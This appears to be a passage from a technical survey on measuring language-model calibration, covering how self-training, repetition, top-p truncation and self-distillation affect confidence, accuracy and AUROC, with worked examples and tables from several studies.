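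Log loss splits in the same way. Miscalibration contributes 0.154 of model B's 0.765 nats, leaving a remainder of 0.611. For model C, miscalibration contributes 0.044 nats and the remainder is 0.500. Log loss differs from squared error mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. When confidence in a wrong answer rises from 90% to 99%, squared error goes from 0.81 to 0.98, while log loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 nats. Log loss is therefore good at detecting a model that has become nearly certain of its mistakes. But a few answers can dominate the average, and it becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to even one right answer. Comparing log loss with entropy, as described earlier, also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

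### Level and discrimination

A model's confidence can be too high overall (a fault in level), or it can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones (a fault in discrimination). Training can change either without changing the other, and the two faults need different fixes.

To measure the level of confidence, we can refit the temperature by dividing the model's logits on labelled questions by different values and keeping the value that gives the lowest log loss. A result above 1 means the model was overconfident, and a result below 1 means it was underconfident. Model B gives its chosen answer 90%, so the logits of the two options differ by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. Its accuracy of 70% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so the temperature is 2.197/0.847 = 2.59. After this correction, B has the same confidence, Brier score and log loss as the base model, so on these questions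 the training only raised its confidence. Model C needs a temperature of 1.58 to remove its unwarranted confidence, and what it learned still shows in its corrected log loss of 0.500 nats, well below the base model's 0.611.

Berta and colleagues build on the general result that calibration error measured with a proper score equals the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove. Adjusting a single temperature is a very simple recalibration, and it can't correct a model that is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others given with the same confidence. It also can't lower the model's confidence in its chosen answer to a two-option question below 50%, so it can't calibrate a model that is right less than half the time on such questions.

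Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Model D has 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 112,500 of them and equal confidence in 85,000, so the AUROC is (112,500 + 42,500)/210,000 = 0.74.

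AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can't detect overconfidence that preserves that order. In the audit, it is 0.5 for all four original models because none of them varies its confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats AUROC's insensitivity to scale as an advantage, because the percentages that models state are often on the wrong scale. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't test whether the confidences match accuracy. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but a study of whether self-training causes overconfidence can't ignore the scale, since the dispute is about the level of confidence.

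Correcting a model's confidence level usually doesn't improve how poorly its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Grimbly tested seven open models on 500 four-option questions, in English and translated into 16 African languages. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Starting with the African-language questions it was most confident about, a model could answer only 7.6% of them while keeping its error rate at or below its English one. Recalibrating the confidences for each language lowered the calibration error but didn't raise this share, because a strictly increasing adjustment doesn't change their order.

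Changing the temperature always preserves the order of a model's confidences across two-option questions, but with more options it may not. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and those of another 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%. At a temperature of 2, confidence on the first question falls to 47% while the second stays at 50%, so the order reverses. Sumit and colleagues therefore recomputed AUROC after changing the temperature instead of assuming it was unchanged.

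AUROC can also fall after training when a model has improved. Suppose a model gives 900 answers 90% confidence and gets 800 right, and gives another 100 answers 60% confidence and gets them all wrong, for an AUROC of 0.75. Training then corrects those 100 answers and raises their confidence to 90%. The model now makes half as many mistakes and is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC has dropped to 0.5 because the mistakes that were easy to spot are gone. Grimbly found a related effect of difficulty when the English test kept only its hardest questions, so that accuracy matched the African languages. Nearly all of the difference in AUROC disappeared, since the models' confidence also separated right from wrong answers poorly on hard English questions.

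AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of answers, but users often rely most on the answers a model is surest of, so some researchers also report accuracy among the most confident answers, such as the top fifth. This can reveal new mistakes at the top of the ranking that improvements lower down would offset in the AUROC. Like AUROC, it doesn't measure whether the model's confidence levels match its accuracy. It is also less precise because it uses only part of the data. A fifth of a 600-question test is 120 questions, and if 87% of them are right, the 95% margin of error is about ±6 percentage points.

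### Correlation is not calibration

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, confuse level with discrimination. They trained six instruction-tuned models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only low average next-token entropy. Accuracy rose for all six models on all five benchmarks, and confidence rose with it in the training runs they plot. They acknowledge that a model can be confidently wrong, which could make the method fail badly. But because confidence correlated with accuracy, they conclude that the model "is well-calibrated overall".

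A model can be overconfident even if its more confident answers are more often right. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 99% confidence and gets 400 right, then gives another 500 with 90% confidence and gets 200 right. It is right twice as often when it is more confident, and its AUROC is 0.71. But its mean confidence is 94.5% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 34.5 points.

Confidence and accuracy can also rise together during training while overconfidence grows. Model C's confidence rose from 70% to 90% while its accuracy rose from 70% to 80%. If both rose steadily, they would be perfectly correlated across checkpoints, even though the overconfidence gap grew from 0 to 10 percentage points.

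Prabhudesai and colleagues draw the reverse inference. They found little correlation between accuracy and the model's certainty about its final-answer tokens, and took this as a sign that the certainty is poorly calibrated. The base model in the audit is a counterexample because it is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence never varies and so can't correlate with accuracy. This doesn't cast doubt on the accuracy gains, but the paper doesn't show whether those gains justified the added confidence.

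### Traps in comparing two checkpoints

Even the right measure can give a wrong answer when a model is tested on its training questions, which is a common problem. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions for four of their five benchmarks because they wanted to improve the model on the questions it faced. They used no labels, so the test is a fair measure of accuracy for that purpose, but it poorly predicts calibration on new questions. The direction of the error depends on the training method. A model trained with correct answers may remember them, which makes its confidence look more justified than it will be elsewhere. Training a model to be certain raises its confidence on the training questions in particular, so its calibration may look worse there than elsewhere.

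Comparisons between checkpoints can also mislead if the method of measuring confidence changes. For example, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises agreement among samples from 70% to about 84% on a two-option question. Using fewer samples can also raise measured agreement. If a model is split evenly between two answers, the more common one makes up 62% of ten samples on average but only 56% of fifty, because the tester always counts whichever answer is ahead.

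The wording of the prompt can have an even larger effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) tested six open models by showing them a multiple-choice question with one proposed answer and asking how confident they were in it. The study placed the same answer to the same question either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's, and tested every option as the proposed answer. Models were up to 26% more confident in answers framed as their own. The table gives the average increase in percentage points for each way of asking, along with results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

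| Reading | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Worded rating, "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The increase varied greatly between models, from 2.5 points in the larger Llama model to 46.1 in the larger Qwen model for worded ratings. Calibration was worse when the answer appeared as the model's own, so the extra confidence didn't reflect better knowledge. Only one of the four options can be right, but confidence in them totaled roughly 198% to 315% under that framing and 135% to 243% under the other.

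Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting answers as the user's to reduce overconfidence. When comparing checkpoints, keeping the framing the same matters more. A tester who showed the base model an answer from the user and the trained model its own answer could find a rise as large as model B's even if no training had taken place. The chat format alone has a smaller effect. On the same questions, the instruction-tuned models' calibration error, read from the option letters, averaged 2.7 points higher with the chat format than without it.

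The starting model's calibration can also obscure what training changed. The model that Sumit and colleagues retrained began with a mean confidence of 96.3%, so its confidence could rise by at most 3.7 points, however much the gaps between its logits grew. It was also so overconfident that any training that lowered its confidence would reduce its calibration error, whether or not its confidence became more informative. To avoid both problems, they fitted a temperature to the starting model on half of the test questions and applied it to the later model on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. This measures how much training changes a model that began roughly calibrated.

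Very high confidence also produces ties. In the same starting model, 283 of the 600 chosen answers had a probability of at least 0.999999. After rounding, many of these would be equal, and AUROC could no longer distinguish them. A training method that only softened the probabilities would then separate the ties and seem to improve discrimination. Sumit and colleagues avoided this by keeping the log-probabilities at full precision. Researchers must also agree on how to count ties. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts ties as zero, which would lower model D's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.54 and the base model's from 0.5 to 0.

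Binning inflates the measured ECE when each bin holds few answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers close to 70% confidence, and we sort them into ten bins of 20. By chance, each bin's accuracy will differ from its confidence by about 8 percentage points on average, so the measured ECE will be about 0.08 even though the true value is zero. With 2,000 answers it would be about 0.03. Berta and colleagues tested classifiers with a known calibration error, and most methods that fitted and measured the error on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials. Versions that used separate data did so in 13% to 34%. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) smooths the data instead of binning it. The overconfidence gap needs neither bins nor smoothing, which is a good reason to report it first.

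The gap has sampling error. For model C, 1,000 questions give a gap of +0.10 with a 95% margin of about 0.025. With 30 questions, as in a year's AIME problems, the margin would be 0.14, too wide to rule out that the model was calibrated.

Comparing the two checkpoints question by question usually narrows the margin. If model C corrected 100 of the base model's answers and introduced no new errors, the margin on the change in the gap is about 1.9 points, compared with 3.8 if we treat the two tests as unrelated. A paired bootstrap estimates this margin for real data by repeatedly drawing questions at random with replacement and recomputing the change. Grimbly asked each question in several languages and with its options in several orders. It resampled whole questions because treating each version as independent would make the margin look too small.

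Finally, an average can hide opposite errors, even in a reliability diagram. Suppose a model gives all its answers 80% confidence, and it is right on 95% of 500 science questions and 65% of 500 law questions. It is underconfident by 15 points on science and overconfident by 15 points on law, but the overall gap and the ECE are both zero, and the diagram's only point lies exactly on the diagonal. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence varied between question sets and, on a test with four levels of difficulty, grew as the questions got harder. Self-training could make a model more overconfident on hard questions and less underconfident on easy ones, with little change in the average. Reporting the gap separately for each subject or difficulty level would reveal this.

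### The smallest sufficient set

Most benchmarks already supply what these measurements need, which is a confidence score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer. Even so, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A study of self-training needs at least the following:

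- labelled questions that were not in the training data
- answers to the same questions from the checkpoints before and after training
- the same method of reading confidence for both, including the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of samples
- the top-answer accuracy of each checkpoint
- the signed overconfidence gap of each, with a confidence interval for the change
- one measure of discrimination, such as AUROC with half credit for ties

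Accuracy and the gap are enough to tell models A, B and C apart. The discrimination measure is needed for cases like model D, which matches the base model on both but has learned to give lower confidence to answers that are more likely to be wrong.

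## Confidence rising while accuracy stands still: a controlled experiment

In the comparison of three training recipes, Model B gained 20 points of confidence but no accuracy. Sumit and colleagues produced a milder version of this result when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own unchecked answers. In each round, they sampled 3,000 answers from the model at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95, then fine-tuned it for two epochs, or passes through the same question-and-answer pairs. After every round, they tested it on 600 multiple-choice exam questions not in the training set. The table gives the averages of three runs with different random seeds.

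| | Before training | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Top-answer accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Overconfidence gap, from a calibrated start | about 0 | +0.049 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Accuracy fell by about four questions in 600, and the change in AUROC was within sampling error. But the model's confidence ended almost five points above its accuracy, with little variation between runs. The average next-token entropy of the answers it generated for training fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats.

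The answers the model was surest of also became less reliable. Of the 120 answers in the most confident fifth, about 104 were right before training and 96 afterward. That difference is barely larger than the margin of error for so few questions, but average precision also fell, from 0.782 to 0.741, and the 95% interval for the fall excluded zero in every run. Average precision is calculated by finding, for each right answer, the share of right answers among all those ranked at least as high in confidence, then averaging these shares, so the top of the ranking counts most.

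Sumit and colleagues originally set out to test the idea that calibration worsens before accuracy does, but only one of the three runs supported it. They separated the level of confidence from discrimination after seeing the data, so that part of the study is more tentative than a confirmed prediction.

### Why the raw calibration error barely moved

Without any correction, the model's ECE started at 0.391 and rose by only 0.015 over the five rounds, because its confidence was already close to 100%. The change becomes visible at the temperature (10.5 on average) that calibrated the starting model.

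Suppose the logits of the top two options differ by 21. At a temperature of 1, the model's confidence is almost exactly 100%. Correcting the temperature to 10.5 shrinks the difference to 2 and lowers the confidence to 88.1%. If training widens the original difference to 25.2, the uncorrected confidence still rounds to 100%, but the corrected confidence rises to 91.7%.

The uncorrected error can also make a large shift look like an improvement. In one version of the experiment, half of each round's training answers came from the original data sets instead of the model. This lowered the raw ECE by 0.072, and someone using the raw probabilities would have found the model less overconfident than before. But someone who had corrected the model once at the start and kept that temperature would have found it underconfident by 19 points.

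Even the corrected ECE shows little harm from standard self-training. It rose from 0.074 to 0.090, and refitting the temperature on labels would have lowered it only to 0.089. Most of that error is unrelated to the overall level of confidence, and with so few questions much of it may be chance variation within bins, so the signed gap is clearer evidence.

### Why exact samples give no average push

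Sumit and colleagues give a short argument that training a model on its own outputs does not necessarily make it more confident in them.

Training on an answer y changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises ln p(y), the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. This direction is the gradient, written ∇ ln p(y). If the answers are exact samples from the model's own distribution, each answer turns up with probability p(y), so the average direction is

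Σ p(y) ∇ ln p(y) = Σ p(y) × ∇p(y) / p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the rule that the derivative of ln p is the derivative of p divided by p. The two factors of p(y) then cancel. The sum of the gradients equals the gradient of the sum, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

With two options we can check this by hand. Suppose a model gives A 70% and B 30%. Training on A pushes the difference between their logits up by an amount proportional to 0.3, the probability that A didn't have. Training on B pushes it down by an amount proportional to 0.7. A turns up 70% of the time and B 30%, so the average push is

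0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The less likely answer turns up less often but pushes harder, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The argument covers only the average update, and strictly only the first update of each round, because the model answers all 3,000 questions before training starts to change its parameters. It also doesn't imply that the model's answers stay varied. Suppose 100 questions all have the 70–30 split, and we sample one answer to each and train until the model reproduces it perfectly. The model now gives 100% to A on about 70 questions and 100% to B on about 30. The average probability of A is still about 70%, but the entropy is zero on every question.

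*A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) proves a general version of this. When each generation learns only from exact samples of the last, the expected probabilities never change, but the actual ones wander until variety disappears. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, gives the speed for a learner that copies the frequencies in its sample. If each generation sees n samples, the chance that two random draws differ falls on average to

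(1 − 1/n)^t

of its starting value after t generations. This is the formula biologists use for the loss of gene variants in a small population. Under the 70–30 split, two draws differ 42% of the time. With ten samples per generation, that falls to about 25% after five generations, and with one sample it falls to zero after the first.

Fine-tuning usually stops well short of perfect copying, so models lose variety more slowly. The networks' own biases also affect the rate. In Gilestro's tests, two small sequence generators spread probability onto items absent from their training data and lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted.

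### How repetition and truncation sharpen the model

The standard loop departs from exact sampling in two ways. First, it trains on the same sampled answers for a second epoch. By then the model has already moved towards those answers, so they are no longer samples from its current distribution and the pushes need not cancel. Each question has only one sampled answer, and the second pass moves the model further towards it, as in the example of perfect copying.

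The other is top-p sampling. Suppose one token has a probability of 96% and another has 4%. Exact sampling picks the second token one time in 25, and the pushes cancel. Top-p sampling at 0.95 never picks it, so every push favours the first token. The effect also reinforces itself, because a sharper model has more steps where one token is above 95%. In the experiment, the sampler had only one token available at 73% of steps at the start and at 90% after five rounds.

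Sumit and colleagues removed each departure in turn. They summarize the result as the entropy kept per round, which is the average factor by which next-token entropy changes from one round to the next. A factor of 0.795 means that a model loses about a fifth of its entropy each round.

| Training | Runs | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p (standard) | 3 | 0.795 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 1 | 0.856 |
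| Two passes over half of the answers, top-p | 3 | 0.881 |
| One pass, top-p | 3 | 0.944 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1 | 1.003 |

With both departures removed, entropy barely changed, going from 0.292 nats in the first round to 0.296 in the fifth. The argument predicts this result, but it comes from a single run.

Sumit and colleagues conclude that repetition causes most of the sharpening and truncation the rest. Truncation can't be the main cause, because most of the sharpening remained without it. The case for repetition is less clear, because a single pass also halves the number of training steps. The run on half of the answers had as many steps as the single-pass run but used each of them twice. It achieved more than half of the improvement, so part of the apparent effect of repetition may come from longer training.

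An independent experiment supports the role of truncation. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) fine-tuned two small models on machine-written continuations of Wikipedia articles. In each generation, they fine-tuned the original model for one pass on text from the previous generation. They scored how little the text repeated itself, with human text scoring 88.8. Over nine generations, SmolLM2's score rose from 90.8 to 91.6 with exact sampling, but fell from 87.4 to 47.4 with top-p at 0.95 and from 83.0 to 24.4 with a temperature of 0.9.

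But exact sampling isn't always better. With GPT-2, an older model, it kept the text varied but made it far less like human writing, and the final model predicted human text worse than any of the others trained on randomly sampled text. An unlikely token is sometimes a mistake, and a model trained on its own exact samples learns those mistakes too.

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's entropy without any information about which answers are right. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses training with random rewards. In its simplified model, these rewards alone leave entropy unchanged to a first approximation. But GRPO also limits how far an update can change a token's probability. For the kind of distribution a pretrained model has, the limit on increases lowers entropy and the limit on decreases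 raises it. A developer can therefore lower or raise a model's entropy by adjusting these limits alone.

### Similar entropy, different calibration

If entropy determined calibration, versions of the loop that kept the same entropy would end with the same overconfidence gap. Sumit and colleagues ran 19 versions, and the table lists ten of them in order of entropy. The gap is measured at the starting temperature, so a negative gap means the model became less confident than its calibrated start warranted.

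| Version of the loop | Runs | Entropy kept per round | Overconfidence gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 | 0.795 | +0.049 | 0.704 |
| Most confident half of the answers | 1 | 0.830 | +0.046 | 0.725 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 3 | 0.833 | −0.019 | 0.714 |
| Exact sampling, two passes | 1 | 0.856 | +0.026 | 0.705 |
| Four samples per question, top-p | 1 | 0.856 | −0.094 | 0.746 |
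| Entropy bonus | 3 | 0.858 | 0.000 | 0.715 |
| One pass, top-p | 3 | 0.944 | −0.017 | 0.727 |
| Focal loss | 3 | 0.969 | −0.132 | 0.742 |
| One pass, exact sampling | 1 | 1.003 | −0.073 | 0.703 |
| Half reference answers | 3 | 1.313 | −0.190 | 0.720 |

Three versions kept between 0.856 and 0.858 of their entropy per round but differed in calibration. Exact sampling with two passes left the model overconfident by 2.6 points, the entropy bonus (an added reward for uncertain predictions) left it calibrated, and training on four samples per question left it underconfident by 9.4 points. Two of the three are single runs, so the exact figures could shift, but the 12-point difference between the overconfident and underconfident versions is several times the typical variation between seeds.

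Truncated cross-entropy and confidence-based selection make a similar pair. Truncated cross-entropy ignores every token to which the model already assigns a probability above a threshold, here 90%. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *ForTIFAI*. They argue that overconfidence in self-generated text creates a feedback loop that degrades a model over many generations. They found that models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed, but their tests measured knowledge and benchmark scores, not calibration. They also showed that a fine-tuned model assigns higher probabilities to its own text than to unseen text. This comparison involves no right or wrong answers, so it can't establish overconfidence. In the loop on Qwen3-1.7B, truncated cross-entropy kept the gap small.

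Confidence-based selection trains the model only on the half of its answers it was most confident about. Entropy stayed almost the same as with truncated cross-entropy, but the gap reached +0.046. Training on a random half for the same number of steps ended with a gap of −0.003, so the choice of answers seems to have caused the overconfidence. Sumit and colleagues treat this as a warning rather than a firm result because they tried only one selection rule with one seed.

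A model can also become miscalibrated while its entropy stays flat. The single-pass run with exact sampling lost no entropy and still ended 7.3 points underconfident. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already predicts confidently sharpens its predictions, while shifting weight towards tokens it is unsure of softens them. This explanation fits all their results, but they proposed it afterward and didn't test it separately.

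These comparisons are limited because entropy and confidence come from different tasks. The entropy is per token, over short written answers to the training questions, while the confidence comes from the option letters of exam questions. The table therefore shows that the entropy a developer sees during training is a poor guide to calibration on other tasks. It doesn't show that two models with equal entropy on the same exam questions would differ in calibration, although the example with two answer keys proves that they can. The versions that kept the most entropy generally ended the least confident, but this trend is too loose to separate overconfident from underconfident versions in the middle of the table.

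Accuracy stayed between 55% and 58% in every version, and only a few seem to have improved discrimination. Focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model predicts more confidently, raised AUROC to 0.742. Two exact samples per question did the same. Both left the model underconfident, by 13.2 and 6.9 points respectively. The focal-loss result could partly reflect weaker training, since its advantage over the run trained on half of the answers was within the variation between seeds.

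### Recalibration without new labels

Sumit and colleagues also found that they could correct the later models' calibration using entropy alone. They calibrated the starting model once, with labels, and recorded its average entropy over the answer options. After each round, they chose the temperature that returned the new model to that same entropy on the same questions, without using the labels. The table compares the resulting ECE with the ECE from keeping the original temperature and from refitting it on labels.

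| Model and training | Original temperature | Entropy matching | Refitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, standard | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 1.7B, focal loss | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| 1.7B, half reference answers | 0.192 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| 8B, reference answers only (one run) | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Entropy matching came within 0.010 of refitting on labels for every version except the one trained with label smoothing. Label smoothing trains a model to leave some probability for other tokens, which probably changed the shape of the distribution as well as its temperature. The focal-loss model kept its better discrimination after the correction, with an AUROC of 0.750 against 0.699 for standard training. A developer could therefore combine focal loss with entropy matching to get a model that ranks its answers better and has about the right level of confidence.

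Restoring the old entropy can correct calibration, even though entropy contains no information about which answers are right. That information came from the labels at the start, and it remained valid because accuracy and the ranking of answers had hardly changed. If a model was right 57% of the time both before and after training, its old average confidence is still the correct one, and restoring the old entropy roughly restores that confidence.

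Entropy matching fails when accuracy changes. In the earlier comparison, training raised model A's confidence and accuracy together from 0.7 to 0.9, so A stayed calibrated while its entropy fell. Entropy matching reverses this fall by setting the temperature to 2.59, which lowers confidence back to 0.7. Accuracy remains at 0.9, so the correction changes the overconfidence gap from 0 to −0.20.

Model B has the same entropy as A and would get the same temperature, but that temperature is exactly right for B because B's accuracy never rose. Model C, with an accuracy of 80%, would end up underconfident by 10 points. We need labelled answers to tell which of these models we have.

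Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, encountered this problem with the method that inspired entropy matching. They took models that had undergone instruction tuning or similar training and adjusted their temperature so that their predictions resembled those of the original pretrained model, which was usually better calibrated. This made the models underconfident. Luo and colleagues attribute this to questions on which the two models choose different answers. On those questions, the pretrained model's confidence reflects the accuracy of its own answer, but the later model's answer is more often right.

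Their remedy is to fit the temperature only on questions where the two models agree. Across 57 subjects, this lowered the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%. Fitting the temperature on each subject's small labelled set instead lowered it to 9.7%.

The remedy doesn't work for model A, however. Suppose A corrected 200 of the base model's 300 mistakes and kept its other 800 answers. Of those 800, 700 (87.5%) are right, but the base model gave each one 70% confidence. Matching on these questions alone still produces a temperature of 2.59 and a gap of −0.20. An answer is more likely to be right when a better model keeps it, and the base model's confidence doesn't reflect this. The example is extreme because the base model's confidence never varies. In practice, the answers that change are often ones the base model was unsure of, so leaving them out helps more.

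### Repeated prompting and other forms of self-improvement

Sumit and colleagues describe *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) as the closest work to their own. That paper reports that repeated self-improvement can make language models systematically overconfident. In most of its experiments, however, the model is not trained. It answers a question, writes feedback on its answer and then revises it, for several rounds. Its parameters never change, so any rise in confidence comes from the earlier answers and feedback in the prompt.

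These experiments contain some evidence of overconfidence. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, accuracy among the high-confidence answers fell between the first and fifth rounds. But the main measure is ECE, which doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. In the other model, Llama-2-7b-chat, accuracy generally fell over the rounds, so a rising ECE there could come from worse answers rather than higher confidence.

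Repeated prompting doesn't change every model's confidence in the same way. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models review their answers and stated confidence up to five times. A Llama model became less confident on all three question sets they plot, while a Qwen model became more confident. Their prompt asked the models to improve their confidence estimates, which may explain part of the difference from the study by Huang and colleagues.

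Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned both models. Accuracy and calibration improved in Llama-2-7b-chat, but both worsened in the model trained on reasoning examples. Huang and colleagues suspect that the training data suited the second model poorly. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues had generated that data with LLaMA-2-13B-chat and Gemma-7B-it for *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* (2024). Neither model was therefore trained on its own outputs, so this isn't self-training by the definition used here. The results also don't establish a general effect, because one model improved and the other got worse.

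The advice on when to recalibrate is also inconsistent. The abstract says that recalibrating after every round reduces ECE the most, but the results section reports the lowest ECE when the model is calibrated once, after all the rounds. The second fits better with Sumit and colleagues' findings, since a temperature set at the start can become wrong as training continues.

Sumit and colleagues deliberately left out any signal about which answers were right. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested training with such a signal in *EPICAR*. They used the STaR method to train each model for three rounds on only its own correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. To measure confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability it assigned to "yes". The table shows each measure before and after training.

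| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.408 → 0.430 | 0.101 → 0.124 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.676 → 0.765 | 0.093 → 0.273 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.727 → 0.710 | 0.196 → 0.179 |

Yeom and colleagues report mixed results, although they write that this kind of training consistently harms calibration. The 8B and 4B models both became more accurate. The 8B model also became slightly better calibrated, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers a little less well. The 4B model's calibration error nearly tripled, even though its confidence separated right from wrong answers much better.

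## Confidence and accuracy rising together: self-distillation and reward training

Self-distillation and reward training both add information about which answers are right, so a model's confidence and accuracy can rise together. The model becomes more overconfident if its confidence rises more than its accuracy. Several papers from 2026 conclude that this happens, but their own tables often show accuracy rising more.

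### How a teacher's certainty could reach the student

Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce studied self-distillation in models that end each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". They used two methods. In SDFT, introduced by Shenfeld and colleagues, the teacher sees a worked demonstration from the data set. In SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the teacher sees a correct answer the model produced earlier in training.

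As in other self-distillation, training moves the student's probability for every token towards the teacher's, including the tokens in the confidence line. A teacher that can see the solution is likely to put nearly all its probability on "1.0" in that line, so the student learns to write "1.0" even though it can't see the solution.

The quantity that training minimises is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At a single position it is

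KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q ln(q / p)

where q is the student's probability for a token and p is the teacher's. It is zero when the two agree, and large when the student gives substantial probability to tokens that the teacher considers very unlikely.

### Three propositions and what they assume

Zhang and colleagues support this argument with three propositions. The first assumes that the teacher's extra context contains information about whether the answer will be right that isn't in the question. The student then can't reproduce the teacher's chance of success exactly. Its best estimate of that chance, by squared error, is the student's own chance of success.

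Suppose that half of all hints are good and raise the teacher's success rate on a question to 90%, while the other half are misleading and lower it to 10%. A student without a hint succeeds 50% of the time. The student doesn't see the teacher's hint, so its best estimate of the teacher's success rate is 50%. This estimate matches the student's own accuracy only because the student's success rate equals the teacher's average. Demonstrations usually help, so their effects don't balance out.

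The third proposition covers this more realistic case. It assumes that developers choose contexts that help. Its conclusion, that the teacher succeeds more often than the student on average, follows almost directly from that assumption. If developers use only hints that help, a student that copies the teacher's 90% confidence but succeeds 50% of the time is overconfident by 40 points.

The second proposition concerns entropy. By a standard result, the teacher's average entropy is lower than the entropy given the question alone if the extra context is informative about the reasoning that follows. Zhang and colleagues add that matching the teacher forces the student to become sharper too, but this doesn't always follow. Suppose the student can't tell apart two equally common kinds of question. The demonstration makes the teacher 90% sure of answer A on one kind and 90% sure of B on the other.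 The teacher's entropy is always 0.325 nats, but the student that minimises the average KL divergence gives each answer 50%, for an entropy of 0.693 nats.

They don't cancel on the confidence line, where the teacher favours a number near 1.0 on every question. This probably explains why stated confidence rises so easily. But the demonstration in the SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher may simply be copying that number rather than expressing certainty about the solution. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

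The direction of the KL divergence also affects the student's confidence. Suppose a calibrated teacher gives answer A 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the other half, and the student can't tell the halves apart. A is right 70% of the time overall, but minimizing reverse KL leads the student to give it 75%. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) instead uses forward KL, which swaps the student and teacher in the formula. Without the paper's cap on each term, minimizing forward KL would lead the student to give A exactly 70%.

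None of the three propositions predicts how the overconfidence gap changes during training, because none includes the student's gain in accuracy. A student might start with 70% confidence and 50% accuracy, then copy the teacher's 90% confidence and reach 85% accuracy. Its gap would shrink from 20 points to 5 even though its confidence rose.

### The gap narrowed in all eight comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on choosing the right software command (tool use). The table gives accuracy, mean stated confidence and the gap between them. Strict ranking is AUROC with no credit for ties.

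| Model and task | Training | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 | 0.307 |
| | SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 | 0.387 |
| | SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 | 0.571 |
| Qwen, tool use | None | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.0 | 0.085 |
| | SDPO | 66.2% | 97.3% | 31.1 | 0.504 |
| Olmo, science | None | 33.8% | 83.1% | 49.3 | 0.488 |
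| | SDFT | 45.2% | 88.2% | 43.0 | 0.397 |
| | SDPO | 63.0% | 94.9% | 31.9 | 0.505 |
| Olmo, tool use | None | 54.4% | 91.1% | 36.7 | 0.351 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 98.1% | 30.5 | 0.503 |
| | SDPO | 68.0% | 98.5% | 30.5 | 0.494 |

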